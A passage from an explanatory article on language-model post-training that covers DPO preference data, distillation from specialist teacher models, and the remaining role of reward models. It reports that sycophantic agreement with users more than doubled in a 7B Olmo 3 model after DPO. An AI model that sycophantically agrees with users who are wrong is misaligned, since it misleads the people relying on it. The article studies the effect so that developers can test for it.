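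This shortcut can have side effects. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning. Training only on the Qwen pairs produced more sycophancy than training only on the GPT-judged pairs. These results come from DPO, but a reward model trained on the same pairs might learn the same preference. A team that borrows such data should include test prompts in which the user is wrong.

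Distillation replaces the reward model with a teacher model. DeepSeek V4, MiMo Flash V2 and Nemotron 3 Ultra all use specialist teachers to train a student on responses it generates itself. Training minimises the KL divergence between student and teacher. If the student assigns a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher assigns it 0.1, that token adds ln(0.5/0.1), or about 1.6, to the loss. The teacher's probabilities therefore act much like a reward for each token.

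Some of the matching problem remains, because the teacher has to give useful probabilities on text the student wrote. Nemotron's second round uses refreshed teachers, which resembles refreshing a reward model between rounds. The specialists also need training. Lambert and Timbers say MiMo's specialists went through older styles of post-training, so any reward model used there would have to suit a specialist rather than the final model.

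In the Interconnects interview that accompanies the survey, Lambert says reward models still exist but are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. Timbers adds that most leading developers have dropped DPO and now include preferences in the reward during reinforcement learning. Choosing a reward model therefore matters most for tasks that no program can check, such as explaining something clearly or deciding when to refuse. If a team trains on these tasks alongside maths and coding, it should measure the reward model's on-policy accuracy on them separately, because good results on checkable problems could hide near-chance accuracy on the rest.
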